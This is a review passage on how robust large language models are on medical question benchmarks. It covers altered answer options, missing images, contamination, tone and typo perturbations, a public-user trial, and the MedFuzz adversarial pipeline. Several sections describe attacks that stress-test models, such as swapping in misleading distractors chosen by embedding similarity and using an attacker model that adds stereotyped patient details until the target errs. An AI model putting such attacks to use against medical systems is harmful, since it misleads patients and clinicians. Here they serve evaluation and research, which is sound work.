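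Unsound questions probably don't explain most of Llama 3.3 70B's drop in accuracy. It scored 42.6% on the 68 checked questions and 41.7% on the 1,259 MedQA questions from the larger study. If a third of the larger set were unsound and Llama got all of those wrong, its score there would be about 29%. This comparison is rough, because the small sample of checked questions has a margin of error of about 12 points. Unsound questions could matter more for the best models. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4% on the same 1,259 questions, and some of its "errors" may be reasonable choices of the second-best treatment.

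### Being right in all seven versions

Cocchieri and colleagues combine the seven results into two measures:

- ReAcc = questions answered correctly in all seven versions / N
- ReCon = questions with the same choice in all seven versions / N

ReAcc is worst-case accuracy over seven versions of each question. ReCon also counts questions on which the model chooses the same wrong answer every time.

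ReAcc is a strict, worst-case measure because a question counts as correct only if the model answers all seven versions correctly. A model that answered each version correctly 87% of the time, with independent errors, would have a ReAcc of only 38% (0.87⁷).

ReAcc also can't exceed the accuracy on the hardest version. On MedQA, GPT-5 mini scored between 90.1% and 94.5% on six of the versions and 72.4% on the "none" version, so its ReAcc could be at most 72.4%. Its ReAcc was 65.9%, compared with the 46% expected if errors were independent across versions, so its errors clustered strongly on the same questions. Without the "none" version, its ReAcc was 81.9%.

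The next table shows how much that version affects the overall results. Each of the last three pairs of rows lists a general model and then a medical model built from it.

| Model | Mean accuracy (%) | ReAcc (%) | ReCon (%) | ReAcc without "none" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4 | 58.0 | 62.8 | 72.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.7 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 45.6 | 50.7 | 68.4 |
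| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2 | 35.8 | 39.8 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1 | 8.9 | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| Med42 8B | 58.0 | 12.9 | 19.2 | 29.1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 57.1 | 14.8 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| MediPhi 3.8B | 54.9 | 11.6 | 15.8 | 27.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 20.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 52.1 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 24.9 |

Cocchieri and colleagues conclude that medical specialisation did not improve robustness. MediPhi and MedGemma had lower ReAcc than the general models they came from, but Med42 had higher. Without the "none" version, all three medical models had higher ReAcc than their general counterparts, by 10, 2 and 4 points, so the conclusion depends largely on one of the seven versions. The researchers suggest that medical training may train a model to answer as if one of the listed answers is always correct. Their conclusion covers only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

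The study also tested each model only once on each version, and the reasoning models ran at default settings that allow random variation, so chance may account for some of the inconsistent answers.

### Wrong options chosen to mislead

An attacker can also leave the correct option in place and replace a distractor. Xian, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Assessing biomedical knowledge robustness in large language models by query-efficient sampling attacks*, replacing one drug name with another, or one disease name with another, from lists of about 2,300 drugs and 9,800 diseases.

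The program chose replacements by how closely their meaning resembled that of the correct answer. It used an embedding in which related names are close together, from a model trained on the UMLS knowledge graph of relations between medical concepts. If k is the correct answer, e is a candidate and h(k, e) is the distance between them, the program picks e with probability:

p(e) = h(k, e)ⁿ / Σ h(k, e′)ⁿ

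The sum is over all candidates e′. A negative n favours names similar to the correct answer, a positive n favours dissimilar ones, and n = 0 makes every name equally likely.

The table shows attack success rates on MedQA questions whose options include disease names. An attack with eight tries succeeded if any of the eight replacements led to a wrong answer.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Random name, one try (%) | Similar name, one try (%) | Random name, eight tries (%) | Similar name, eight tries (%) |
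|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 39.6 | 10.1 | 15.7 | 25.8 | 34.9 |
| MedAlpaca 7B | 49.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Palmyra-Med 20B | 44.1 | 16.9 | 21.5 | 33.2 | 35.1 |

Similar names usually worked better than random ones. Dissimilar names sometimes did too, and a few obscure ones worked repeatedly on different questions and models, including the drug technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a radioactive substance used in medical scans.

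MedAlpaca's vulnerability was concentrated in some of the questions. If each random name had an 8.4% chance of making the model fail any question it first got right, trying eight names would make it fail about 50% of those questions at least once, but it failed only 21.7%.

These models are old and answered fewer than half of the original questions correctly. Some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which a new distractor could easily change.

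Matching names by type also does not guarantee that the new option is wrong. In one vignette, a woman who takes phenelzine, an antidepressant, develops a severe headache after a wine tasting. The question asks what is most likely to be elevated, and the correct option is blood pressure, because phenelzine can react dangerously with substances in wine. When the program replaced a distractor with "parathyroid hormone", the model's answer changed from right to wrong. But the woman also has a significant vitamin D deficiency, which often raises parathyroid hormone, so the new option is not clearly false, although blood pressure is still the better answer.

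In another successful attack, the correct answer was type 2 diabetes and the new distractor was "diabetes". An examiner would probably reject that distractor, because a patient with type 2 diabetes does have diabetes.

### Answering without the question or the image

A model that scores well without seeing the question must be getting information from the options or from memory. Cocchieri and colleagues gave three models only the options. Random guessing would score 25%, but GPT-5 mini scored 45.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3% and gpt-oss-120b 41.3%. On the medical parts of MMLU, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 52%.

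The question about the newborn's foot was one of the questions GPT-5 mini got right this way. The options were enough to suggest its topic. According to the model's reasoning summary, the brace treats clubfoot, and reassurance is typical for flexible metatarsus adductus.

The summary also describes the model as recalling a MedQA question, but this is weak evidence of contamination because the prompt told the models that they had trained on the dataset and should recall the answer from memory. In another case, GPT-5 mini supposedly recalled how long a muscle relaxant lasts, then made a lucky guess at the right setting time for alginate, a gel-forming material.

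In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a preprint from Microsoft Research, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed images instead. They tested six models on questions from the medical journals *NEJM* and *JAMA* that pair a short vignette with scans or photographs. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* ones. These scores alone don't show a fault, because a vignette may contain enough information to identify the disease.

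The researchers then changed the answer options of 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text. Random guessing would score 20%, and GPT-5's accuracy was as follows.

| Options | Without the image (%) | With the image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7 | 66.3 |
| In a new order | 32.0 | 70.9 |
| All four distractors from other questions | 20.0 | 90.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 37% without the image. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it often declined to answer, which is arguably the best response when the image is missing.

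The bottom row helps to explain GPT-5's 37.7%. Replacing the distractors removed its whole advantage over guessing, so it must have been using the original set of options. It may have remembered that set from training, or worked out the most likely answer from how the options related to one another. This test can't distinguish between these explanations. The 90.9% score with the image can be interpreted more favourably, as evidence that GPT-5 used the picture and could rule out unrelated diagnoses when it saw one.

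With the answer options reordered, there were ten fewer correct answers without the image and eight more with it. These differences could be due to chance.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The models often failed to choose the answer that matched the new image, although the researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

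*Nature Medicine* published these stress tests on 26 June 2026, according to Topol (2026), a cardiologist who writes about medical AI. Topol's announcement lists Claude 3.5, which was not among the six models in the preprint's image-removal tests, so the published results may differ from those above.

In a more extreme case, a Stanford group's own model reached the top rank on a standard chest X-ray benchmark without access to any images, according to the group's paper as quoted by Marcus in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. A high rank on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

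### Memorised answers or an unfamiliar format

Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop in accuracy on "none" questions as a sign that models match patterns from their training instead of reasoning. Contamination would be an extreme case, in which a model has memorized the text of the correct option and fails when it is removed. Another explanation is that models have the medical knowledge but tend not to choose answers like "none", perhaps because such answers were rarely correct in their training questions.

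Many of the errors did not come from missing knowledge, because the models could answer the same questions without options. On MedQA, Llama 3.3 70B scored 83.1% without options and 41.7% when "none" was the correct option. So on at least 83.1 − 41.7 = 41.4% of the questions, it gave the right answer in its own words but failed to choose "none". For MedGemma 4B, the same calculation gives at least 68.3%. These results do not rule out contamination, because the version without options keeps the vignette word for word, and a model that had memorised the answer could still produce it.

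Cocchieri and colleagues found more direct evidence that models avoid "none". When they hid the question and made "none" one of the four options, gpt-oss-120b chose it 16.0% of the time, GPT-5 mini 5.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.2%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Faulty clinical reasoning can't explain these low rates, because the models had no question to answer. But the instruction to recall the answer from memory probably lowered the rates, since "none" was not in the original questions.

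Gu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced one distractor with "Unknown", which would have been the appropriate answer without the image. Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points, roughly as expected if the models ignored the new option and chose among the other four.

Longer reasoning seems to help. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b and the much larger non-reasoning model Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same accuracy on the original questions (82.3% and 82.4%), but scored 54.4% and 42.0% when "none" was correct. A reasoning model may be more likely to reach its own answer first and then notice that it is not on the list. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

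Contamination is still plausible because many test questions are public. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 298 radiology questions, and spot checks found some of the questions online word for word or nearly so, though this does not show that a model memorised them.

Exam dates offer a better test of memorisation, because a model cannot have memorised an exam that appeared after its training ended. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (2026) found no substantial effect of direct contamination in two checks based on exam dates and the models' reported training cutoffs, though models could still have learned from paraphrased questions in study materials. Access to these exams is restricted, so the result may not apply to public test sets such as MedQA.

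The tendency of models to avoid "none" explains the largest losses better than contamination does, especially for small models that score below chance. This failure could still matter in practice. If a patient or doctor gave three possible diagnoses, all wrong, to a model that almost always picks from the list, it would choose one of them.

High scores on ordinary exam questions do not rule out a drop in newer models' scores when the answer options change. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on unaltered US licensing questions. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, o3-mini had the highest original score, 95.6%, but lost 16 points when the options were changed.

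Two further experiments would help to separate the explanations. One would make the "none" change both to public questions and to new questions of similar difficulty, written after the model's training ended:

Estimated effect of memorisation = accuracy drop on public questions − accuracy drop on new questions

If the two drops were equal, memorisation of specific questions could not explain them. In the other experiment, the model would first be given a few solved examples in which "none" was correct. If this removed most of the drop, the unfamiliar format would be the main cause. Neither Bedi and colleagues nor Cocchieri and colleagues gave their models such examples.

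## From exam questions to unfamiliar cases and real patients

Changing the options of an exam question leaves the case the same, but under distribution shift the case is new, or the person describing it writes in a way that exam writers never would. The systems trained on emrQA lost 20 F1 points or more when tested on notes from another source. Large language models are trained on far more varied text than those systems were, but that text includes many exam questions, and the models' best-known scores also come from exam questions.

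### Exam questions that punish the usual answer

People who have learned one way to solve a problem often keep using it when it no longer fits, a habit psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to test whether language models do the same. Their test, mARC-QA, appears as M-ARC in the option-order experiments by Warner and colleagues.

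The questions look like US licensing questions, but each uses at least one of these devices:

- A familiar cue appears next to a fact that rules out the familiar conclusion.
- The vignette gives too little information to justify the usual test or treatment, and one option is to seek more. This option appears in 53 of the questions.
- A measurement lies close to a well-known cut-off for treatment, but the patient's circumstances make that cut-off irrelevant.

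In one question, a patient who takes an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots, has become less alert. Doctors worry that such patients may be bleeding in the brain, so the usual answer is a CT scan of the head. But this patient has anencephaly, which here means having no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. The correct option is to obtain more clinical information. GPT-4o got the question wrong, reasoning that an abnormal EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, could point to a bleed, although nobody would expect a normal EEG from a patient without a brain.

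No doctor would meet this case, because babies with anencephaly rarely live more than a few days and none of the patients in mARC-QA are infants. Kim and colleagues accept that their questions are unlikely to come up in practice, and say they aim to expose failures of reasoning. Some questions are more ordinary, such as what to do first for a patient who appears unconscious. GPT-4o also missed the answer to that one, which is to try to wake the patient.

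The researchers kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought it reasonable for a new medical graduate, so most errors are unlikely to come from missing knowledge. The best models available around the end of 2024 got about half of the questions right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 50%, and o1 scored 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%, but they had only two hours for the test, or 72 seconds per question, so some of their errors may be due to rushing.

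Most of the physicians chose the wrong answer on 20 of the questions, which could mean that the answer key was faulty. Kim and colleagues argue otherwise because DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on 45% of these questions and consistently wrong on 40%, whereas ambiguous questions should have produced inconsistent answers. This counts against ambiguity, but a plainly wrong key would also make a good model consistently "wrong". Wrong keys would most likely be among the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most of the physicians missed, but the researchers inspected these and found no systematic flaw.

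### Newer models on the same questions

Later models closed the gap. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models from 2025 on mARC-QA at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast did not differ significantly from the physicians' 66%. With only five physicians, the confidence interval for the human average runs from 55% to 75%, so the study could not have detected a modest difference in either direction.

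The interval for Claude Opus 4.1, 74% to 76%, is misleadingly narrow because it can only reflect variation between repeated runs on the same questions. For 100 new questions of the same kind, the margin of error would be about 8 points.

Better reasoning is the most likely cause of the improvement, since reasoning models also did better than non-reasoning models within the study. But the questions are on a public website, so the newer models may have scored higher partly because they were trained on them. Some of the gain could also come from choosing to ask for more information more often. If that option is usually correct where it appears, this could raise a model's score even if the model didn't examine each case more closely.

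Only the strongest models have scored highly on this test. Warner and colleagues report a mean of 36.8% across their range of models, many of them small. GPT-5 still made errors of this kind on another benchmark. *MedEinst* (2026) sorts such errors by how the model handled the decisive piece of evidence. Some models never mentioned it, while others mentioned it and chose the most common diagnosis anyway. Others, including GPT-5, invented a biological mechanism to make the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. Longer reasoning can help a model notice a contradiction, but it can also lead the model to explain the contradiction away.

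### The same complaint in a different tone

Plain-language rewording changes an exam question's vocabulary, but patients' messages also differ from exam questions in tone, punctuation and layout. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered these features while trying to keep the clinical facts the same.

The test cases were 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a patient's question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. The set excluded cases in which the patient's sex would matter, such as ovarian cancer. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3 in two sizes and Palmyra-Med 20B, a medical model. Each model wrote a free-text reply, and Llama 3 8B then extracted its answers to three questions: should the patient manage the problem at home, should they see a clinician, and do they need a test, referral or other medical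 resource?

The table gives the share of advice that changed after each alteration, minus the share that changed when the researchers repeated the original message. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages.

| Alteration | How the researchers made it | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | Llama 3 8B exchanged male and female terms | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
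| Gender removed | Llama 3 8B made the text gender-neutral | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Uncertain tone | Llama 3 8B added words such as "maybe" and "I think" | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful tone | Llama 3 8B added exclamations and words such as "really" | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Exclamation marks | Replaced full stops | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Typing errors | Changed or added letters at 3% of positions | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
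| Extra spaces | Added spaces or line breaks at 1.5% of positions | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Lower case | Converted all the text | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Upper case | Converted all the text | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The paper's headline figure, an average shift of about 7–9%, applies only to advice about managing at home. For the other two questions, the shift averaged 2 to 3 points.

Colourful language had the largest effect. In one example, a patient with melanoma who is taking immunotherapy reports a new rash, and the altered message begins "Oh god, I've developed a rash". Some of the shifts caused by tone may be defensible, because a doctor could reasonably take such words as a sign of distress or severity, and "I think I've developed a rash" is weaker evidence of a rash than the original statement. Extra spaces or capital letters are no reason to change advice, but they still changed advice about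 managing at home in 5 to 6 more cases out of 100 than repeating the original message did.

Overall accuracy against clinicians' answers did not change, but certain harmful errors became more common. When questions were rewritten in colourful language, models wrongly told patients to manage at home in about 6 more cases per 100 than when the original wording was repeated. Other errors must have become rarer, and perhaps models also sent fewer people to a doctor unnecessarily.

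### Differences between women and men

After several of the alterations, advice to women worsened more often than advice to men. With extra spaces in the text, for example, models made about 7% more errors for female patients. Advice on whether to see a clinician generally changed more for women, and the models more often wrongly dropped the recommendation for them. Advice on managing at home varied more for men in several conditions, but a larger share of women were wrongly advised to stay at home.

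The women and men in the two datasets had different complaints, so these gaps do not prove that the models treat identical patients differently. The gender-swapped messages are a better comparison because they keep the complaint the same, and swapping the gender did change the advice. Gourabathina and colleagues also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. Similar gaps appeared between the patients guessed to be women and those guessed to be men, so deleting "female" from a record may not remove the difference.

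The researchers also tested whether models could name the diagnosis in 1,333 cases, mostly from MedQA. They presented each case as a vignette, as a conversation with a simulated patient, or as a summary of that conversation. Altering the cases reduced accuracy by about 7 points on average. The researchers describe the problem as worse in conversation, but they report nearly equal drops of 7.5 points for vignettes and 7.6 for longer conversations. The losses are also oddly uniform. Converting a vignette to lower case reduced accuracy by 7.7 points, as did swapping the patient's gender. Some of the loss may therefore come from something that all the altered versions had in common.

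### Comparing models with people

A shift in a model's advice is more worrying if doctors would have given the same advice for both versions of a case. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements to make this comparison in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. The dataset has 800 texts made from 200 cases. Three medical students, from a group of 36, answered the same three questions about each text, though the paper calls them clinicians. The models were GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med 70B.

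The models recommended managing at home far less often than the students did, with an average gap of about 37 points. The paper also concludes that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students. That conclusion depends on mutual information, a measure of how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to the altered one:

MI = Σ P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

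Here a is the answer to the original, b is the answer to the altered version, and the sum covers every combination of yes and no. The measure suits raters who say yes and no about equally often, but it gives low values to those who nearly always give the same answer. Suppose a student recommends managing at home for half of the patients, and a change of tone turns 10% of the yes answers to no and 10% of the no answers to yes. The mutual information, with natural logarithms, is 0.37. A model that recommends it for 2% of patients, and whose answers never change, gets 0.10. The models in this study recommended managing at home for almost nobody and tests for almost everybody, so their low values are poor evidence of instability.

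MedPerturb also compared original vignettes with AI-written conversations and summaries. In this comparison, the students' advice changed more than the models' did. After reading summaries, students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and tests or other resources 20% less often. The researchers counted changed answers, so a rater who gave nearly the same answer to every case would look stable. The summaries may also have left out important symptoms, in which case the models should have changed their advice too.

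*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor study, avoids most of these problems. It recruited ten practising physicians with an average of 12 years' experience and took the majority view of three physicians on each original case as the correct answer. It then measured how far the models' accuracy fell when GPT-4o changed the patient's gender or tone. The five models tested date from 2024 and 2025, although the study appeared in September 2026.

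GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' average of 90.5%, but lost 10.1 points when the tone became colourful. Qwen2.5 32B lost 15.9 points. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 lost more than 12 points after every type of change. MedGemma 27B had the lowest accuracy on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, to exclude those in which the rewriting had changed the clinical picture. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in points, across the four types of alteration.

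| | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The physicians' figures had to be close to zero because the researchers chose the cases to make them so. The main result is the models' losses, which range from negligible to severe. Sensitivity to tone therefore varies between language models, and a hospital could reduce it by choosing a different model.

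The studies seem to disagree about the direction of the errors. *The Medium is the Message* emphasises advice that wrongly reduced care, while *Sense and Sensitivity* found that most models recommended too much care and often did so more after the alterations. This is partly because *The Medium is the Message* counts only changes towards less care in its measures of harm. If advice becomes more erratic, errors will increase in both directions, but those measures would record only one. The studies also used different models and obtained the answers in different ways.

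### Members of the public with a chatbot

In all of these experiments, researchers or programs gave the model a written case. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let ordinary people decide what to type. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet) or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they would normally turn to at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

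Three doctors wrote ten scenarios with enough detail to make the best course of action clear. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema suddenly develops a very severe headache. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what to mention.

Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice. The conditions they named counted as correct if at least one was on a list drawn up by four other doctors. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. Each group provided 600 responses.

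| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named by the model alone (%) | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Relevant condition named by the model in conversation (%) | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Relevant condition named in the user's answer (%) | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Right course of action, model alone (%) | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Right course of action, user's answer (%) | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

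The control group did better than the people given models at naming a relevant condition. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of somewhat under 50%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the correct course of action. About 43% of all responses on that question were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The models alone had a much smaller advantage in choosing a course of action than in diagnosis. Llama 3 named a relevant condition almost every time but chose the right level of care in fewer than half of its answers, so even a perfect conversation could not have made its advice on care reliable.

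### What users left out and what they did with the answers

The success rates for naming conditions show roughly where the information was lost. Averaged over the three models:

- Loss before the model named a relevant condition: 94.9 − 68.6 = 26.3 points
- Loss between the conversation and the user's answer: at least 68.6 − 34.5 = 34.1 points

At least 56% of the loss came after a model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions barely better than chance. Part of the loss reflects users' shorter lists, which had fewer chances of containing a correct condition. Users might have found the choice easier if the most dangerous possibility had come first, with an explanation of why it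 mattered.

The 26-point loss is harder to explain, because users left out some facts and models misread others. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in seven of those, but apparently never did in the other nine (30% of all the conversations read). In one conversation about gallstones, the user never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

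Thirty per cent is close to the first loss of 26 points, so omissions could account for most of it. But with only 30 conversations, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. A model may also still guess the condition from incomplete facts. The models made mistakes too. In two conversations, the model gave a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some users never asked for a diagnosis and instead asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

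One pair of conversations shows how hard the two causes are to separate. Two users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between similar messages, but only the second user said the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage. The advice to the first user was still dangerous, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

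Neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions (236 questions in total) where users succeeded less than 20% of the time. When GPT-4o played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. This is a reason for caution about conversation tests with simulated patients, including those in *The Medium is the Message* and MedPerturb.

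However, the participants were acting out a scenario. Real patients may know more about their own pain and describe it more carefully, but they may also be more frightened. All three models date from 2024, and no comparable trial shows whether people get better results from 2026 models.

### Missing facts and the failure to ask for them

A model that misses the diagnosis when given all the facts needs better reasoning or training, but a more knowledgeable model would do little better if it never received the facts. The mARC-QA results mostly show the first kind of failure, as do the changes in advice caused by tone and spacing, since the altered messages kept the clinical facts. The trial by Bean and colleagues shows both kinds.

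An extra experiment could separate them. Researchers could take the facts that each user actually typed, rewrite them as a tidy vignette, and give that to the model:

- Effect of missing facts = accuracy with the full scenario − accuracy with the tidy vignette
- Effect of wording and conversation = accuracy with the tidy vignette − accuracy in the original conversation

The distinction is a little less clear than the formulas suggest, because finding the missing facts is part of a doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients first say and the organised cases in most tests. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and history matched the final one in 66 cases. *Reasoning in Real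 World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes models' difficulty with this task to their training, which teaches them to continue the text they receive but gives them little training in identifying what is missing from it.

More recent evidence supports the view that models ask for too little information. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) rebuilt 500 medical conversations and stopped them at different points. At each point, a model responded to what the patient had disclosed so far, and GPT-5.5 sorted the response into one of four actions. When the right action was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of responses did so, even with a short prompt to guide the models. More often, the models recommended care too early.

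This seems to conflict with the recent success of reasoning models on mARC-QA, where about half of the questions offer "seek more information" as an option. But choosing that option from a list is easier than deciding to ask without being prompted. The two tests also used different models, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the format.

### Other languages and countries

Most comparisons between languages use different national exams, so a lower score could mean a harder exam. Strasser, Anschuetz and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* by using Swiss practice questions professionally translated into German, French and Italian. Each of the 114 text-only questions has the same content and answer in every language, so its translations are in effect paraphrases of one another.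 Contamination is also unlikely, since the answer key is not public.

The researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and two versions of Llama 3 ten times each. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 87%, but that range includes differences between models and prompts as well as languages, so the effect of language alone was much smaller. Language still had a statistically significant effect, and results were best in German. Instructions in English generally helped, even when the question was in another language, although the best models did about as well with instructions in the language of the question.

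The models had to answer with letters only, without reasoning first, so the differences might be smaller for current reasoning models. All three languages are European and have a great deal of written text for models to learn from. The study did not test languages in which models have seen little medical writing, where larger losses seem likely.

Moving a question to another country can change the correct answer as well as the wording, because guidelines, available drugs and health services differ. When Strasser and colleagues examined the explanations that GPT-4o and Claude gave for wrong answers, they needed a separate category for misunderstandings of the Swiss context, such as which care takes place in hospital. In a British trial by Bean and colleagues, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, in a single conversation.

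Translation tests cannot detect such errors if the answer key stays the same, so a better test would set the same case in two countries whose guidelines differ.

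## Programs that search for a question the model gets wrong

In most experiments so far, researchers chose a change in advance and applied it to every question. A program can instead read the model's answer, alter the question and repeat until the model makes a mistake. This is closer to what a determined attacker would do, but it also gives the model more chances to fail.

People once had to write such questions by hand. To test Med-PaLM 2, Google's 2023 medical model, researchers wrote adversarial questions meant to draw out harmful or biased answers, and physicians rated the replies. The questions did not adapt to the model's answers, and each new one took an expert's time. Two later systems, MedFuzz and DAS, use language models to write the questions.

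### How MedFuzz alters a question

*MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) borrows fuzzing from software testing, where engineers feed a program unexpected input until it fails. It targets a rule of the US medical licensing exam that forbids question writers from using a patient's background to make a wrong answer tempting through stereotypes. Real patients' records follow no such rule, so a high exam score does not show how a model would handle those records.

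MedFuzz uses two models, a target that answers questions and an attacker that alters them:

1. The target answers a MedQA question. It writes out its reasoning, rates its confidence in each option from 1 to 5 and picks a letter. If the answer is wrong, the program moves on to the next question.
2. The attacker receives the question, the correct answer, and the target's reasoning and confidence ratings. It writes a plan for making a distractor more tempting.
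3. The attacker adds details about the patient, such as income, habits or country of origin. Its instructions allow details that appeal to stereotypes but forbid real medical evidence for a distractor, and the correct answer must stay the same.
4. The target answers the new version, with no memory of earlier ones.
5. If the target is still right, the attacker compares the new confidence ratings with the old ones, writes an analysis of why the attempt failed, and tries again. The program stops when the target gives a wrong answer or after five attempts.

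One question describes a six-year-old African American boy with jaundice, anaemia, severe bone pain and swollen hands. His blood contains clumps of long, curved red cells, a sign of sickle cell disease, and GPT-3.5 correctly chose that diagnosis. The attacker then added that the family was poor, that the boy often went to hospital with minor complaints, and that his parents gave him herbal remedies. It also said that the parents came from a region where haemoglobin C, another inherited variant, is more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. GPT-3.5 switched its answer to haemoglobin C.

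The parents' origin is evidence for haemoglobin C, unlike the family's income and its faith in herbal remedies, so the attacker broke the rule against adding real evidence. This evidence makes the altered question legitimately harder than the original, although the curved cells still make sickle cell disease the best answer. The altered question also refers to a picture of the blood test that would settle the diagnosis, but MedQA contains only text.

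### Accuracy before and after the attacks

Ness and colleagues ran MedFuzz on 1,181 questions from the US part of MedQA. They tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier. The attacker was always GPT-4 Turbo, even when it was also the target. They repeated the procedure five times for each question and averaged the results.

The paper shows accuracy only in a chart. Microsoft Research's online article about the study, *MedFuzz*, gives the accuracy figures for the original questions and for up to four attempts, although the paper describes a limit of five.

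| Target | Original accuracy (%) | After one attempt (%) | After four attempts (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 24 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 77.9 | 66.4 | 48.4 | 38 |
| BioMistral 7B | 73.1 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2 | 48.5 | 33.0 | 49 |
| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0 | 42.7 | 28.8 | 51 |
| Meditron 70B | 47.7 | 29.5 | 13.4 | 72 |

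The last column is the accuracy drop after four attempts divided by the original accuracy. This equals the attack success rate because MedFuzz attacks only questions that the target model first answered correctly.

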